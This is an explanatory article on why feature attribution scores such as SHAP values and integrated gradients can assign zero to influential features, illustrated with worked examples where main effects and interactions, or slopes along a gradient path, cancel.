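# How opposite-signed effects cancel and make influential features look irrelevant in attributions

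## What does an attribution score measure, and where are signed effects added together?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by assigning each input feature a number, its attribution, for its share in that prediction. In a model that estimates house prices, for example, the floor area might get +30,000 and the age of the building −12,000. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks compute similar scores for internal components, such as single neurons or the attention heads of a language model (units that move information between positions in a text). In most of these methods, the score is a sum or an average of signed quantities, so positive and negative terms can cancel each other. If they cancel completely, a feature that changes the output gets a score of zero.

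An attribution always involves a comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image in object recognition. They argue that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, conclude that every method involves choices like that of the baseline, and that a score has meaning only relative to those choices.

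### Functional dependence

A model depends functionally on a feature if changing that feature alone can change the model's output. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) measures this dependence by the largest difference |f(x) − f(x′)| over all pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ only in that feature. If the largest difference is zero, the feature is functionally null. Changes can't offset each other in this measure because it uses only the size of the largest one. An attribution instead combines many signed changes into one number, so opposite-signed changes can cancel and the two measures can disagree.

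Whether a model depends on a feature can also vary with the range of inputs considered. A feature may have no influence in a small region around one input, or a derivative of zero at a single point, and still matter elsewhere. A globally irrelevant feature has no influence in any region and a derivative of zero wherever the derivative exists.

A function can also depend on a feature even if the dependence can't be seen in the data. Raskutti and colleagues consider f = ½x₁ + ½x₂ on data in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The function depends on x₁, since the input (0, 0) gives 0 and (2, 0) gives 1, but no two data points differ in x₁ alone. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, say that one can discard a feature over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features have the same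 output. By that definition, one can discard x₁ over the data but not over the whole plane.

### The output when some features are unknown

Many attribution methods need the model's output when only some of the features are known. A trained model has no such output, because it requires a value in every slot. A value function v(S) fills the gap: it is the rule for what the output is taken to be when only the features in the set S are known. Two forms dominate, with xₛ for the known values and Xᵣ for the remaining features:

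Interventional: v(S) = E[f(xₛ, Xᵣ)]

Observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | Xₛ = xₛ]

The interventional form holds the known features at their values, draws the unknown ones from their overall distribution regardless of the known values, and averages the model's outputs. A simpler variant replaces each unknown feature with its baseline value. The observational form also averages the model's outputs, but draws the unknown features from their distribution given the known values. The two forms agree when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise.

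*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which the choice between the interventional and observational forms determines whether an unused feature gets credit. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. Under the interventional form, fixing x₂ leaves the expected output at ½, so x₂ scores zero. Under the observational form, learning x₂ reveals x₁, so the features share the credit equally, and each scores +¼ when x₁ is 1 and −¼ when it is 0.

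Janzing and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the interventional form. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes drawbacks of both forms. The observational form can expose a proxy, such as a feature that stands in for a protected attribute, but computing it exactly requires a separate distribution for each of the 2ᵈ sets of d features. The interventional form runs the model on inputs that could never occur. For example, if a data set contains x₁, x₂ and their product x₃, drawing x₃ independently almost always gives a value that isn't the product of x₁ and x₂. The interventional form is better suited to the narrower question of whether the model itself uses a feature, because it always gives a score of zero to a feature the model ignores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe it as the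 more widely used of the two.

### Shapley values, gradients and integrated gradients

The marginal contribution of feature i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the value function when one adds i to the features already known. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way of dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies it to predictions with features as the players. For a model with d features the Shapley value is

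φᵢ = Σ w(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In words: the average change in v from adding feature i, over all the orders in which one could add the features one at a time. The weights are positive and add up to one, so a negative term can come only from a negative marginal contribution.

The gradient is a more local quantity:

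gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes as feature i moves slightly from its present value. Multiplying it by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's present value and its baseline, gives a rough estimate of how much the output changes when the feature moves from the baseline to its present value.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the single gradient with a whole line of them:

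IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, times the change in the feature's value along that line. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

Shapley values and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all features add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference output. The reference output is f(x′) for a single baseline x′ and the average prediction for SHAP. Completeness is one reason to keep the signs. If one feature raises a prediction by 5 and another lowers it by 3, only signed scores add up to the actual change of 2.

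### Main effects and interactions

The main effect of a feature is the part of the output that depends on it alone, after averaging over the others. An interaction is the part that depends on two or more features jointly, beyond their main effects. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2024) computes the part for a set of features S by averaging out every feature outside S and then subtracting the parts that belong to smaller subsets of S.

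Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 0 when neither feature is known, 2 when only x₁ is known, 1 when only x₂ is known and 4 when both are. The main effects are therefore 2 and 1, and the interaction is the remaining 1. The marginal contribution of x₁ is 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 2.5. For x₂ the contributions are 1 and 2, so its Shapley value is 1.5. Integrated gradients gives the same scores here. Every term is positive, the scores add up to 4, and each score equals the feature's main effect plus half the interaction.

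That last equality holds in general. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) prove in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* that a feature's interventional SHAP value equals its main effect plus half of each two-way interaction that includes it, a third of each three-way interaction that includes it, and so on. These terms can have opposite signs, so a score can be small even when its terms are large.

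The cancellation ratio measures how much the effects cancel. It is one minus the ratio of the absolute value of their sum to the sum of their absolute values. In the example, the effects for x₁ are 2 and 0.5, so none of it cancels and the ratio is 0. Effects of 3 and −1 would sum to 2, while their absolute values sum to 4, giving a ratio of 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the effects sum to zero.

The split between main effect and interaction depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), the main effect of x₁ is 3 and the interaction disappears, although the model and the input are the same. Sarpong and Commey show how changing the baseline can produce a zero score without any cancellation. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½, but the baseline (1, 0) gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because x₁ has the same value in the baseline and the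 input.

### The null-player property

Shapley values obey the null-player axiom, which says that φᵢ = 0 if adding feature i never changes the value function, meaning v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S. Integrated gradients has a counterpart, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b): if the function does not depend on a variable, its attribution is zero.

The axiom guarantees a zero score for a feature that has no effect anywhere, but a feature with a zero score may still have effects, because positive and negative effects can sum to zero. Raskutti and colleagues explain how this can happen in both methods. A feature's marginal contributions may be positive for some sets and negative for others, and its derivative may change sign between baseline and input. They present cancellation as a logical possibility and make no claim about how often it occurs. For Shapley values built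 on causal interventions, they know of no general condition that rules it out and no result showing that it is common.

If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and the outputs differ, completeness requires that feature to have a non-zero score, because no other feature can account for the change. Sarpong and Commey point out that when several features differ, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them has a non-zero score. Real inputs nearly always differ from the baseline in many features.

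The axiom also applies to the value function, not directly to the model. With the baseline (1, 0) in the product example, x₁ is a null player even though the model depends on it. Conversely, in Janzing and colleagues' example, x₂ is not a null player under the observational form, even though the model ignores it.

### Where signed terms are summed

Attributions to internal components involve further sums. The standard experiment is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation (the numbers it computes for one input) with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Each replacement takes a separate run of the model, and *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single text of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching is a fast substitute that multiplies the difference between the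 two activations by the gradient. It estimates the effects of all components with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Across these methods, signed terms come together in the following places:

- Over sets of features: a Shapley value averages marginal contributions to all possible sets of the other features.
- Over background draws: each v(S) is itself an average of outputs, so for f = x₁x₂ with independent features and a mean of zero for x₂, the main effect of x₁ vanishes.
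- Along a gradient path: integrated gradients adds up derivatives from the baseline to the input.
- Over routes through a network: a component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers, and Kramár and colleagues find cases in which the two nearly cancel.
- Over coordinates: an activation is often a long list of numbers, and attribution patching multiplies each coordinate's change by its gradient and adds the products.
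- Over token positions: methods that search for a circuit, the part of a network that carries out a task, often give each connection one score for the whole text, and Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, show that this can hide a connection whose effects differ in sign from one position to the next.
- Over inputs: a ranking for a whole data set averages the scores of many inputs, either with their signs kept (the signed mean) or with the signs dropped first (the mean absolute attribution).

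These sums are often nested. For texts without a fixed template, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) first adds a component's effects over token positions and then averages over examples. Taking an absolute value prevents cancellation only in the sums that come after it. Hiabu and colleagues note that even the mean absolute SHAP value allows cancellation, because a main effect and an interaction can offset each other within each input before the absolute value is taken.

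### Influence on the model and causes in the world

When a feature's attribution score is zero, the model may still use the feature, because its positive and negative effects can cancel. The feature may also have an effect in the world, even if nothing has cancelled.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish an object's true features from the values entered into the model. A loan applicant has an actual income, and the application form has a number in its income field. Changing that number changes the model's output, and the interventional value function requires only this technical cause and effect. "Interventional" therefore refers to changing the number on the form, not the applicant's actual income. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions can be used to answer causal questions about features only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state. The two positions are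 compatible because editing one field leaves the others unchanged, whereas a real change in income would probably alter savings and debts as well.

Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X determines M and M determines the outcome Y. A model that predicts Y from M alone gives X an interventional score of zero. That score is correct about the model, but changing X in the world would still change Y. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and assume that a feature the model uses must affect the outcome. In one of their simulations, hidden variables drive both the features and the outcome, so the prediction function uses every feature even though changing any of them in the world would not change the outcome.

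## How can a feature that changes the prediction have a Shapley value of zero?

A feature that changes the prediction has an interventional Shapley value of zero when its main effect and its shares of the interactions cancel exactly.

### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

Write mₛ for the part of the output that belongs to a set of features S, so that m₁ is the main effect of x₁ and m₁₂ is its interaction with x₂. The result of Hiabu and colleagues then reads, for feature k:

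φₖ = mₖ + ½ Σ mₖⱼ + ⅓ Σ mₖⱼₗ + … + (1/d) m₁…d

The weights come from averaging over the orders in which features can be added. If we add features one at a time, an interaction enters the value function only when its last member is added, and that member's marginal contribution includes the whole interaction. Each member is last in half of the orders if the interaction has two members and in a third if it has three, so the average divides the interaction equally among them. *InstaSHAP* (2025) traces this equal division back to Shapley's 1953 paper.

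With two features, x₁ contributes its main effect m₁ if it comes first and m₁ + m₁₂ if it comes second, where m₁₂ is the interaction. Its Shapley value is the average, m₁ + ½m₁₂. If m₁ isn't zero, the Shapley value is zero only when m₁₂ = −2m₁, which makes the two contributions m₁ and −m₁. So the other feature has to reverse the effect of x₁. If it only weakens or removes the effect, the Shapley value keeps the sign of m₁.

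### A worked example

Hiabu and colleagues illustrate this with the function m = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, where both features have mean zero and variance one and their correlation ρ is 0.3. They consider the input (1, −0.7). The value function needs four numbers:

| Known features | Expected output | At (1, −0.7) with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ρ | 0.6 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 1 |
| x₂ | x₂ | −0.7 |
| Both | x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ | −1.1 |

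If only one feature is known, the product term averages to zero, because the other feature has mean zero. If neither is known, the term averages to 2ρ, because the mean product of two such features is their correlation.

The main effect of x₁ is x₁ − 2ρ = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The interaction is 2x₁x₂ + 2ρ = −1.4 + 0.6 = −0.8, and half of it is −0.4. The SHAP value of x₁ is therefore 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the cancellation ratio is 1. Averaging the marginal contributions gives the same result, because x₁ adds 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it comes first and −1.1 − (−0.7) = −0.4 if it comes second.

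For x₂, the main effect is −0.7 − 0.6 = −1.3 and the interaction share is again −0.4, so its score is −1.7. This equals the difference between the prediction of −1.1 and the average of 0.6, so completeness holds and the entire difference is attributed to x₂.

The prediction still depends on x₁. With x₂ at −0.7, the slope in x₁ is 1 + 2x₂ = −0.4. The output is −1.1 at x₁ = 1, −1.5 at x₁ = 2, and −0.3 at x₁ = −1.

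Hiabu and colleagues call the zero misleading. People familiar with SHAP are likely to object that a plot of the feature's scores over all inputs would show that x₁ matters. Hiabu and colleagues reply that such a plot doesn't correct the score that the person with this particular input sees. They add that interventional scores depend partly on the model's outputs for inputs outside the data, so two models that agree on every realistic input can have different plots. This second reply applies to interventional scores whether or not any effects cancel.

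### Zero scores and zero slopes

The cancellation doesn't require the features to be correlated. If they are independent, ρ is 0 and the SHAP value of x₁ simplifies to x₁ + x₁x₂ = x₁(1 + x₂), which is zero for every x₁ when x₂ = −1. The function is then −1 − x₁, so the output falls by 1 for each unit increase in x₁, while the SHAP value of x₁ stays at zero.

The slope, 1 + 2x₂, is zero at a different place, x₂ = −0.5. There the output is −0.5 whatever the value of x₁, but the SHAP value is ½x₁. The following values are for x₁ = 1:

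| x₂ | Main effect of x₁ | Interaction | SHAP value of x₁ | Slope in x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| −0.7 | 1 | −1.4 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| −0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The zeros differ because the SHAP value includes only half of the interaction, whereas changing x₁ with x₂ fixed produces the main effect and the whole interaction. The whole interaction offsets the main effect at x₂ = −0.5, and half of it does so at x₂ = −1. Between these two points, the score and the slope have opposite signs for any positive x₁. At x₂ = −0.7, for instance, the score of 0.3 might suggest that raising x₁ would increase the output, but the output would fall.

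The score is also zero whenever x₁ = 0. Zero is the feature's average value, and there the main effect and the interaction are both zero, so no cancellation is involved.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes a feature's standalone effect from its in-context effect. The standalone effect is the average change in the prediction when the feature's actual value is inserted into rows of background data. The in-context effect is the average change when the feature goes from background values to its actual value while all other features stay at their actual values. With two features, the standalone effect is the main effect, the in-context effect is the main effect plus the whole interaction, and the SHAP value is halfway between them. Oh calls a feature "reversed" if the two effects have opposite signs and both are large enough to pass a threshold for practical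 relevance. In the original example, the two effects are 0.4 and −0.4.

### A tree in which the decisive feature scores zero

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) discusses the most compact example, a regression tree with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. The input to explain is (1, 1), where the output is 1.

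For this input, x₁ fixes the output. As long as x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ has no effect, and the output can change only if x₁ changes. The scores nevertheless favour x₂. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), who introduced the tree in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, assume that the features are independent and that all four inputs are equally likely. The interventional and observational value functions are then the same:

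| Known features | Inputs in the average | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 3/4 |
| x₁ = 1 | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 5/4 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

If x₁ is revealed first, the expected output rises from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of +1/4. If x₁ is revealed second, the expected output falls from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of −1/4. The Shapley value of x₁ is the average of these contributions, which is 0. The sign changes because x₁ = 1 rules out different outputs in the two cases. When x₂ is unknown, x₁ = 1 rules out −1/2 and 3/2, whose average of 1/2 is below 1. When x₂ = 1 is already known, x₁ = 1 rules out only 3/2, which is above 1.

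In the decomposition, the main effect of x₁ is 1/4. Subtracting the average output, 3/4, and the two main effects, 1/4 and 1/2, from the output of 1 leaves an interaction of −1/2. Each feature receives half of the interaction, −1/4, so the score of x₁ is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. The contributions of x₂ are 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 and 1 − 1 = 0, which average to a score of 1/4. The decomposition gives the same result, 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The score of x₂ stays positive because x₁ reduces the contribution of x₂ to zero without making it negative.

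Létoffé and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the standard value function is flawed. They also show that the effect doesn't depend on the jumps in a tree, using a continuous function with a parameter α, defined on the square where both features range from 0 to 2. For a positive α and a uniform background, its expected output at (1, 1) is 1 − α with no feature known, 1 with x₁ known, 1 + α with x₂ known and 1 with both known. The marginal contributions of x₁ are therefore +α and −α, which cancel, so its score is zero for every such α. With α = 1/4, the numbers are the same as for the tree.

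This function also rises with x₁ everywhere on the square. At x₂ = 1 and α = 1/4, the output climbs from 0 at x₁ = 0 to 3 at x₁ = 2. So a feature can have a Shapley value of zero even when raising it always raises the output. This couldn't happen with a single baseline, because every marginal contribution would have the same sign, positive if the baseline value is below the actual one and negative if it is above. But a background contains values on both sides of the actual one. The low outputs at small x₁ pull the average below 1 when x₂ is unknown, while the high outputs at large x₁ pull it above 1 when x₂ = 1 is known.

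A classification tree from the same 2026 paper shows the decomposition with three features. Its output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1, and 0, 4 or 7 otherwise. At the input (1, 1, 2), the main effect of x₁ is −5/12. Its shares of the interactions are −1/8 (with x₂), +11/24 (with x₃) and +1/12 (with both). These shares add up to +5/12, which cancels the main effect and makes the score zero. Interactions can also offset one another, as the shares of −1/8 and +11/24 partly do here, so a score can be zero even without a main effect.

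### Opposite signs in trained models

Main effects and interactions of opposite sign occur in trained models, not only in examples constructed to give an exact zero. Hiabu and colleagues decomposed a model of bicycle rentals built with the tree-based method xgboost. The hour of the day has a strong main effect, with high rentals at commuting times. It also interacts strongly with whether the day is a working day, and working days have more rentals in the morning than the main effects alone would imply. On a non-working morning, the interaction must therefore be negative, opposing the positive main effect of the hour. The working-day feature has no main effect in this model and acts only through interactions.

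In a model of medical insurance costs, Oh found that smoking has a large standalone effect and an interaction component that changes sign at a body-mass index of 30. The interaction adds to the effect of smoking on one side of that value and partly cancels it on the other. The cancellation is too small to hide smoking's influence.

Using eight data sets and six types of model, Oh also compared pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values. Between 45% and 57% of the pairs received different labels for how the feature acts, such as "amplified", "redundant" or "reversed", so features with similar scores often behave differently. These percentages don't estimate how often effects cancel, because two features can have different labels without either being reversed.

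### How the zero moves with the background

The zeros in these examples depend on the background distribution. For Hiabu's function at (1, −0.7), the SHAP value of x₁ is 0.3 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the features and both have mean zero and variance one. It is zero only because ρ is 0.3. With independent features it would be 0.3, and with a correlation of 0.6 it would be −0.3, although the model, the input and the prediction are the same in all three cases.

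More generally, with these means and variances, the score is zero wherever x₁(1 + x₂) = ρ. For ρ = 0.3, this holds at (0.5, −0.4) and (2, −0.85) as well as (1, −0.7). The score is no longer zero on the line x₂ = −1, where it is −0.3 for every x₁.

The score of x₁ also depends on the background means and the choice of value function. If the mean of x₂ in the background rises from 0 to 0.2, with the other means, the variances and the correlation unchanged, the score of x₁ at (1, −0.7) becomes 0.2. If the mean of x₂ stays at 0 but we use the observational value function, and the two features follow a joint normal distribution with ρ = 0.3, x₁ scores about 0.41 at the same input.

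Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove a result that explains why the background has this influence. An interventional SHAP value is the average of the Shapley values that the feature would get against each background row as a single baseline. For the tree, the separate scores at (1, 1) are:

| Baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1/2 | 0 |
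| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Averaging over the four rows gives the scores of 0 and 1/4. If a share p₀₀ of the background rows are (0, 0) and a share p₀₁ are (0, 1), the score of x₁ is ½(p₀₀ − p₀₁), which is zero only if the two kinds of row are equally common. If 40% of the rows are (0, 0) and 10% are (0, 1), x₁ scores +0.15, and swapping the shares changes its score to −0.15.

We can thus explain the same zero as a main effect offsetting an interaction, or as comparisons with some baselines offsetting comparisons with others, because these are two ways of grouping the same terms. Against (0, 0), x₁ has a main effect of 3/2 and an interaction of −2. Against (0, 1), it has a main effect of −1/2 and no interaction, because x₂ has the same value in the input and the baseline. Averaging over all four rows gives a main effect of 1/4 and an interaction of −1/2, as before.

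*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) gives a formula for the score against any single baseline (r₁, r₂) in models with main effects and a product term. For Hiabu's function, the score is (x₁ − r₁)(1 + x₂ + r₂), which at (1, −0.7) equals (1 − r₁)(0.3 + r₂). The baseline (0, 0) gives 0.3, (0, −0.3) gives 0 and (0, −1) gives −0.7. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point, so there is often no obvious reason to prefer one of these baselines. Filling in zeros, means or medians can give fundamentally different scores.

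Merrick and Taly show that such averaging can hide an influential feature in a trained model. They explained a five-feature model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals. Averaged over the background, the hour of the day scored 3, against 47 for temperature. But its scores against single background rows were spread widely on both sides of zero, and in more than 60% of these comparisons the hour had the largest absolute score of any feature.

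Merrick and Taly found a similar pattern in a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one highly educated person with a low prediction, education had an average score of −0.01. When they grouped the background rows by the scores those rows produced, education scored +0.08 against a group with 28% of the rows, but −0.15 against another with 10% and −0.47 against a third with 2%. Weighting the group averages by size gives a cancellation ratio of roughly 0.9.

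A feature that scores zero against a broad background can have a nonzero score against a narrower one. Merrick and Taly explained why a loan-default model predicted that a high-income applicant was a risk. Compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each scored 0.00. Compared only with the accepted applications, they scored 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. But cancellation may not account for all of the original zeros. Comparisons with similar applicants produce scores near zero, and many such applicants in the background would bring the average close to zero even if no scores had opposite signs.

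Restricting the background can also turn an interaction into a main effect. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) gives an example in which the slope of x₁ is 3 in one region of the data and −3 in another, depending on x₃. Shapley values that use the whole data set as background assign half of this interaction to x₃, so the scores of x₁ have slopes of only 1.5 and −1.5 within the regions. Recomputing the Shapley values for the same model, with each region's own data as background, gives slopes close to 3 and −3, because x₃ does not reverse the effect of x₁ within a region.

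In practice the background is often a small random sample, so a score that should be exactly zero may not come out that way. If Hiabu's two features are normally distributed and the background consists of 100 random rows, the score at (1, −0.7) varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this variation in trained models by repeating explanations with different samples of 100 rows. For one credit decision, two runs shared none of their top three features. They caution that some of the variation may come from the random choice of feature sets, which their experiment didn't fully control.

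*RelShap* (2026), by contrast, finds that drawing the background from the training data or the full data makes a negligible difference if their distributions are similar. Both findings can hold. Two large samples from the same distribution give nearly the same scores, so a zero in one will be close to zero in the other. But two samples of 100 rows can differ noticeably by chance. A background from a different population changes the value that the estimates converge to, so a larger sample wouldn't restore the zero.

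## What does a zero from a gradient method show?

A gradient method can give an influential feature a score of zero for three reasons. The function may be flat in that feature. The feature may be at a turning point, where the output switches between rising and falling. Or the method may add up positive and negative slopes that cancel. Opposing effects offset each other only in the third case, but the score is the same in all three, and any of these zeros is easy to misread as a sign that the feature is irrelevant.

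### Flat regions

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates a flat region with a small network that adds two inputs and caps the sum at 1, so that f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1). At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so the function is saturated and both partial derivatives are zero. Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input still reaches the cap. The output falls to 0 only if both inputs go to 0.

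A unit that has switched off also creates a flat region. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z) for an input z, so their slope is zero when z is negative. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the output falls from 0.5 at the baseline (0, 0) to 0.1 at the input (−1, −1) entirely because a ReLU switches off, yet the gradients with respect to both features are zero at that input.

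Raskutti and colleagues observed saturation in a trained classifier of handwritten digits. They explained its predictions for ten images of a 0, the five with the highest predicted probability of the correct digit and the five with the lowest. For the correctly classified images, the gradients were close to zero because the final layer was saturated. Multiplying each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline didn't help, since the product was also close to zero. Integrated gradients produced a clear pattern because the gradients were large at points between the baseline and the image.

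Shrikumar and colleagues had found little sign of saturation on the same kind of digits, where gradient times input performed about as well as integrated gradients. The results probably differ because the two studies explained different outputs. Shrikumar and colleagues used the scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities, and these scores don't level off as the probability approaches 1.

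Integrated gradients avoids the problem only if the line from the baseline to the input crosses a region where the slope is not zero. In the capped sum, the slope in x₁ is 1 on the first half of the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and 0 on the second half, so each input scores ½. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that the score is still zero if the whole line lies in a flat region. For example, let f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), with the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0). The sum x₁ + x₂ never reaches 1 on the line, so every slope is zero, although raising x₁ to 2 would raise the output to 1. Smooth units such as the GELU, common in language models, are not exactly flat, but their slopes can be small enough to give a score near zero.

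### Turning points

The function f = 1 − (x₁ − 1)² peaks at x₁ = 1, where its derivative is zero. The derivative is also zero in a flat region, where small changes to the feature have no effect, but any change from the peak lowers the output, by 0.01 for a change of 0.1 and by 1 for a change of 1. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 1 instead of zero. The slope falls from 2 at the baseline to 0 at the peak, so its average is 1, which is also the difference between the two outputs.

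If the input is 2 instead of 1, the turning point lies in the middle of the line. The slope now runs from 2 to −2, so its positive and negative values cancel and the score is zero. Completeness requires a zero here because the output is 0 at both ends and there is no other feature. The baseline Shapley value, which compares the input with a single baseline, is also zero, but nothing cancels in it because its only marginal contribution is the difference between two equal outputs. Whether a zero counts as a cancellation therefore depends on which terms the method adds up.

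### A cancellation in integrated gradients

A feature can also score zero when changing it back to its baseline value would change the output. Take f = x₁ − 2x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). The output is 0 at the baseline and −1 at the input. On the straight line between them, both features equal α, which runs from 0 to 1, so the slopes and scores are:

∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − 2x₂ = 1 − 2α, and IG₁ = ∫₀¹ (1 − 2α) dα = 0

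∂f/∂x₂ = −2x₁ = −2α, and IG₂ = ∫₀¹ (−2α) dα = −1

Along the line, the slope in x₁ falls from +1 to −1. The first half of the line adds +¼ to x₁'s score and the second half adds −¼, so the score is zero and the cancellation ratio is 1. The scores for x₁ and x₂ add up to −1, as completeness requires, so x₂ receives the full −1. But setting x₁ to 0 while x₂ stays at 1 changes the output from −1 to 0. Using more steps to approximate the integral for x₁ wouldn't help, because its exact value is zero.

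The baseline Shapley values are the same. Adding x₁ raises the output from 0 to 1 when x₂ is at its baseline and lowers it from 0 to −1 when x₂ is 1, so its average contribution is 0. The contributions of x₂ are 0 and −2, which average to −1.

The plain gradient at the input is (−1, −2), so it does show that the output responds to x₁. If the slope varies continuously and the feature differs from its baseline, a non-zero gradient alongside a zero from integrated gradients proves that effects cancelled. The slopes near the input are then non-zero, so slopes of the opposite sign earlier on the line must have offset them. The following table compares the examples, and its last column gives the change in output when x₁ alone returns to its baseline value.

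| Situation | Function | Baseline and input | Slope in x₁ along the line | Gradient at the input | Integrated gradients | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat at the input | min(x₁ + x₂, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1, then 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Flat on the whole line | max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | (−1, −1), (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning point at the input | 1 − (x₁ − 1)² | 0, 1 | 2 falling to 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
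| Cancellation | x₁ − 2x₁x₂ | (0, 0), (1, 1) | 1 falling to −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |

Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always give zero for the same feature. They agree on x₁ − 2x₁x₂ because both divide a simple product equally between its two features. If x₂ is squared, integrated gradients gives x₁ a third of the interaction and x₂ two thirds, while the Shapley value still gives each half. For f = x₁ − 3x₁x₂², with the same baseline and input, x₁ therefore scores 0 under integrated gradients and −½ under Shapley values.

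### A network that computes the smaller of two inputs

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to avoid the zeros that come from saturation. Its Rescale rule replaces each unit's slope with the ratio of the unit's change in output to its change in input, both measured from a baseline. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios and the network's weights along each route from a feature to the output, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the feature's change from its baseline. The scores satisfy completeness and need only one backward pass. In the capped sum, the ratio at the ReLU is ½ although its slope is zero, and each input scores ½, as with integrated gradients.

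The Rescale rule fails in a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − max(0, i₁ − i₂)

Suppose that i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. The hidden unit's input rises from 0 to 5 − 3 = 2 and its output also rises from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 1. The network subtracts the unit's output from i₁, which reverses the signs of the contributions on that route:

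| Route to the output | Contribution of i₁ | Contribution of i₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +5 | none |
| Through the hidden unit | −5 | +3 |
| Total | 0 | 3 |

The smaller input, here i₂, gets all the credit. Gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients also give it all the credit. The documentation for the original DeepLIFT software, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, advises users to treat inputs with scores near 0 as unimportant. By that advice i₁ is unimportant, even though setting either input to 0 lowers the output from 3 to 0.

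A defender of the score could answer that i₂ limits the output and that small changes to i₁ have no effect. Shrikumar and colleagues object that the score ignores how the two inputs depend on each other. The hidden unit is on only because of i₁, so if i₁ were 0, i₂ would contribute nothing through it.

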